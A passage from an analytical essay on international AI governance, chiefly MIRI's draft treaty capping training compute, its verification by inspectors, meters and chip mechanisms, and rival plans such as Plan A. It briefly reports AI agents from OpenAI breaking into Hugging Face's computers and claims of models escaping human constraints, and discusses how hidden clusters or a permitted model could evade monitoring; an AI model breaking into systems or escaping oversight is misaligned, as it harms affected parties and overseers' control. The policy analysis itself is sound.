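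Ordinary confidentiality agreements still generally prevent employees from publishing a model's test results, its training methods or an undisclosed accident. Companies have legitimate reasons for these agreements, but they mean that someone like Coxon can give an opinion without being able to publish the evidence for it. One Democratic committee leader told Solender that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. A protected channel to a technically competent regulator would let an employee hand over evidence without giving it to competitors. But employees can report only the dangers they recognise, and OpenAI's staff missed the early signs of the attack on Hugging Face.

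### Security and liberty

The security case for controlling researchers is that they carry knowledge customs checks can't detect. A researcher who remembers how to train a model with a tenth of the compute can help a rival more than a crate of smuggled chips. Some also take documents. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. He stole them while secretly working with Chinese companies.

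But Ding's case shows that prosecutors can already punish theft without restricting everyone of the same nationality. Broad suspicion has driven away people the United States wanted to keep. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to several failed prosecutions of academics. In a 2023 survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, 61% said they had thought about leaving the country, though people who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer. An older case shows how much one departure can matter. In the 1950s American officials suspected the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of communist sympathies, restricted his movements for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the country's missile programme.

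Travel bans are a more serious intrusion, because international human rights law recognises a right to leave any country, including one's own. They also hinder work on AI safety. A Chinese researcher who can't visit the United States can't easily talk to American colleagues about how to control AI models, or help work out how either country could check what the other is training.

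## A treaty to cap training worldwide

A limit on training in one country does not bind developers in another, so researchers in the United States and China would need to check each other's training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a limit that would bind everyone. This draft treaty is the most detailed plan for stopping AI development. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". The treaty would therefore halt progress in general-purpose AI, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe. The AI Futures Project calls such a long halt "Plan S" in a scenario that includes it as an alternative to the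 project's own preferred plan.

### What the draft would forbid

The draft sets four rules on training compute:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^22 FLOP, but stays within these limits, needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The inspectors can see the code and data, and allow only methods on an approved list.
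- Smaller training runs need no approval.

The treaty's main limit on training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times the limit, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit. People could still use both models, because the treaty restricts new training. Its technical body could also make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

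The treaty would require any group of linked AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a registered facility. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold because 16 H100s, used efficiently, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors would also monitor the factories that make AI chips, and the treaty's governing council could cap their output.

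The most unusual articles restrict research. Governments would prohibit or closely supervise work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread over many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. A prohibition would cover teaching and publishing as well as laboratory work.

Without these articles, the compute limits would not stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues assume that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. After a little over four years, a developer could then use 10^22 FLOP to train a model as capable as one that takes 10^24 today, without needing an inspector's approval. At the fastest rate in Barnett's range, a factor of 60 a year, this would take less than 14 months.

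### One data centre under the treaty

Suppose an American company owns a data centre in Arizona with 20,000 H100s, which it uses to run an existing chatbot. On the treaty's first day, American officials and foreign inspectors arrive to make sure nobody removes any chips. The US government registers the site, the type and serial numbers of the chips, and how the company has connected them. It updates the register at least every 90 days. The company keeps its chips, but moving any requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval.

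Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras then watch the site, while meters record how much power the chips draw and how much data they exchange. The company declares what the chips are doing, and inspectors rerun some of the jobs to see whether they get the same results. Inspectors may also require slower connections between chips. Training a large model takes far more communication between chips than answering customers does, so slow connections make secret training harder.

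Suppose the meters show heavy, regular traffic one night among 4,000 chips that are supposed to be used for customer requests. The cause may be innocent, such as a weather simulation that someone forgot to declare. But if the company is secretly training a language model, the training run could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 70 hours. If inspectors cannot tell which it is, the treaty requires the company to switch the chips off.

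China can also make a formal complaint. The US government has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain, by which time the training run could be over. Inspectors who can have the chips switched off are therefore a much better safeguard than the diplomatic procedure.

If the company has broken the rules, the United States must stop the run and punish the company under US law. The Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China, can demand more monitoring, make a country give up chips or call for sanctions. But the Council acts only by consensus, so the United States could block measures against itself. It could also veto the technical body's decision to switch off the chips. China could then impose sanctions by itself and, as a last resort, sabotage the data centre with a cyberattack or bomb it. The United States would have promised in advance not to treat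 a proportionate attack as aggression.

An unregistered data centre would be harder to deal with. The council could order a "challenge inspection", and the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the council's two members, the United States and China, must both agree to each inspection, so either could refuse to let inspectors in. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, and on whistleblowers, to whom every member country must offer asylum.

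### What states can check now

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a United Nations brief by scientific advisers, calls compute one of the most promising things to verify. To count chips, inspectors would start with sales records, trace the chips from manufacturers to buyers, and compare the totals with the register. Smuggling into China has already left large gaps in those records.

Satellites can help find large sites. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100s normally has its own substation and gives off enough heat to show up in thermal images. Aluminium smelters use comparable amounts of power, so inspectors might have to visit them to check for hidden chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether states could find a cluster of 1,000 chips, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Their main text gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above the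 limit, but their more detailed timetable allows two years for the smallest ones.

A developer could use a hidden cluster to break the treaty without coming close to the frontier. A thousand H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in 12 days, but would need about 16 years to match the compute used to train Grok 4. Small-scale cheating is therefore tolerable as long as algorithms improve slowly. Large-scale cheating would be easier to detect, though developers have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. If that method works for much larger models, a developer may not need a large data centre to cheat on that scale.

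In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Samar Ansari rates how ready 20 mechanisms are. These are the ones most relevant to a treaty.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now | Takes many inspectors and is not continuous |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Cannot distinguish AI from other heavy computing |
| Recognising training from power and network use | Usable now if the owner cooperates | 95% accurate in tests, but no one has systematically tested it against deliberate disguise |
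| Chip registry | Needs engineering | Chips emit nothing that border guards could detect |
| Locating chips by signal delay | Needs engineering | A determined state might build equipment to fool it |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research | Not yet provably secure |
| Off-switches inside chips | Needs research | The owner can tamper with the chip |
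| Joint approval of each training run | Speculative | No prototype or agreed way to manage the keys |

Signal delay can show roughly where a chip is because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in Beijing. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

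An off-switch would work like an expiring licence. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits across the chip each need a new digital signature periodically, and disable part of the chip if they do not get it. Together, the circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100 chip. If a majority of a group of governments could approve the signature, no single government could switch off another's chips by withholding approval. In principle, proof of training would let inspectors check a company's account of how it made a model. The company would save copies of the model during training, and inspectors would rerun a few short stretches of the training to check whether they led from one copy to the next.

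The chips do not have to be tamper-proof. A state could alter one chip in a specialist laboratory, but altering thousands this way would be impractical, and inspectors could look for traces of tampering. Ansari worries more about a state hiding a flaw in the design, which the factory would copy into every chip.

Time is a bigger obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, and four more years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work started in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari thinks that distributed training and new chip factories could make such controls impractical by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view. For chip factories, China's slow progress in lithography supports the later date.

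MIRI's draft does not depend on these inventions, because it would put inspectors on site until the technology was ready. Its more serious problem is that AI models have improved since it was written. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not obviously contribute much to creating superintelligence, so the treaty could leave their use largely alone. By October 2026, AI had roughly doubled the speed of research at Anthropic, according to one of METR's calculations. The data centre in Arizona could therefore run a permitted model that was doing prohibited research, and the meters would show nothing unusual. Scher and colleagues accept that models able to automate much of AI research would require more intrusive controls, covering use as well as training.

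### Two milder designs

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, a slower path in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two countries would put 98.5% of AI chips in sites that both audit, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the project. Buteau's *AI 2040 Is a Governance Plan, Not a Forecast* explains that total compute would keep growing under control, with permits sold at auction. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers".

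Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes rules that would allow even more training. Each country would require developers to assess the risks before a frontier training run, and might eventually require a regulator's approval. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would check that the national rules worked and help share the benefits of AI. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. The United States and its allies might carry out the largest training runs as a joint project.

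| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Belfield's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| New general-purpose models above 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden, with few exceptions | Allowed within a controlled expansion of compute | Allowed after a risk assessment |
| Research on better training methods | Forbidden or closely supervised | Slowed, with the results made public | Allowed |
| Building superintelligence | Forbidden until proved safe, perhaps for decades | Delayed until 2040 | No ban |

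Belfield thinks a single training run could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP by 2030, 200,000 times MIRI's limit. The main penalty for breaking the rules would be losing access to chips, which is much less dangerous than an air strike. But it would be a weak threat to China, which already cannot buy the best American chips.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that if Plan A's deal collapsed, the race to superintelligence would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had been no deal. The world would have far more chips by then, and developers could suddenly use them without restrictions. This would hardly matter if a race was already 99% likely to kill everyone, but if the risk was only 10%, Plan A could greatly increase it. Plan A addresses this with "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips if the deal failed. MIRI's draft reduces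 the problem by letting the council cap chip production.

Plan A also depends on much of the same unfinished technology. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman notes that core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring is, by the project's own assessment, behind schedule or not yet begun. Friedman adds that the two countries would still have to trust the equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes monitoring and deterrence in detail but not how the two governments would make decisions. MIRI's draft includes a decision procedure, but it gives both governments a veto.

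### Can governments stop an idea?

Better algorithms are the most serious technical threat to any cap on compute. MIRI would try to limit them by supervising researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, track their jobs and work alongside them in high-risk organisations. This might well stop large projects, since most researchers want to obey the law and stay employed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would be much less effective against a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers.

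Plan A is also meant to slow algorithmic progress, but the research that continues would be published. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, a critic argued that researchers would probably find and publish a method efficient enough to create superintelligence on modest hardware. One of the scenario's creators replied that restricting what researchers can say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that secrecy might not save a treaty, because if the American and Chinese governments both knew an extremely efficient method, each could use it without the other finding out.

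The dispute is partly about how many new algorithms depend on large experiments. If most do, a cap on compute will slow their development without any control of speech, but studies of this have had conflicting results. MIRI's ban is safer if the cap isn't enough, but it would place a heavy burden on everyone else. It might also be unconstitutional in the United States. American law already treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but the courts have never settled whether that is compatible with free speech.

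### Force, power and lost benefits

Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty without the threat of force would not stop a government that wrongly believed superintelligence would benefit it. They cite attacks on Iraq and Iran, including the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010 and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Neither country had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both do, so a strike by either on the other's data centres could start a nuclear war, whatever the treaty said about aggression.

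The best reply is that the danger would exist even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. A treaty would at least add inspections, a complaints procedure and a duty to explain any attack. That is a good argument for rules about force, but carrying out the threat would be no safer under a treaty.

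The treaty would also concentrate power. Amendments would take effect once the United States and China agreed, even if every other member objected. A country that withdrew would have to give up its large clusters and could still face attack if it resumed dangerous work. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is near and somebody could control it. If superintelligence is far off, the treaty would create permanent surveillance to prevent a distant danger.

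Most individuals would notice little of the monitoring, because few own more than 16 H100s. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A on similar grounds. The plan would restrict consumer hardware only if production were on course to about double. Governments could then limit sales with tradable permits or require chips that cannot train AI. Under MIRI's draft, AI researchers would lose much more privacy than consumers, because officials could track where they worked.

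The lost benefits are harder to estimate. Companies could still sell access to existing models and build specialised ones for drug discovery or climate research. But patients and businesses would go without better general-purpose models for years, and investors would lose a lot of money. Scher and colleagues think avoiding even a 10% chance of extinction would justify these losses. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in 10,000 could reasonably reject a halt of several decades and still support Belfield's inspections.

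### Diplomacy in December 2026

Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the treaty to a defensive alliance between former enemies who face an urgent common threat. Neither the United States nor China yet treats superintelligence as such a threat. The United States would have to give up its lead and admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres, though it has not even limited how fast its own companies may advance. China would have to accept a ban on designing more efficient AI chips while it is still behind in making them, and the ban would be permanent unless the council relaxed the rules.

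China has shown some signs of concern. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Such a warning is much weaker than an offer to accept inspections. Chinese and American experts have also discussed AI and security in 14 rounds of unofficial talks since 2019, held by Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, and the Brookings Institution.

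Scher and colleagues expect governments to build up to a treaty in stages. The first two consist mainly of joint declarations, early work on verification, secure lines of communication and advance notice of large training runs. Binding limits come only in the third. By December 2026, governments had taken some of the steps in the first two stages.

The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for AI incidents. If AI agents from one country broke into computers in the other, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's, officials could use the hotline to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. A hotline would be cheap and useful even to governments that wanted no limits on AI, but it would not let either side verify the other's explanation.

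On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and promised outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

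Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He leaves office on 31 December, so a successor will have to pursue the framework. A year is very little time to negotiate a treaty with inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear arms treaty in 1991. The AI Futures Project expects AI to automate AI research in less time than that, before the end of 2028.
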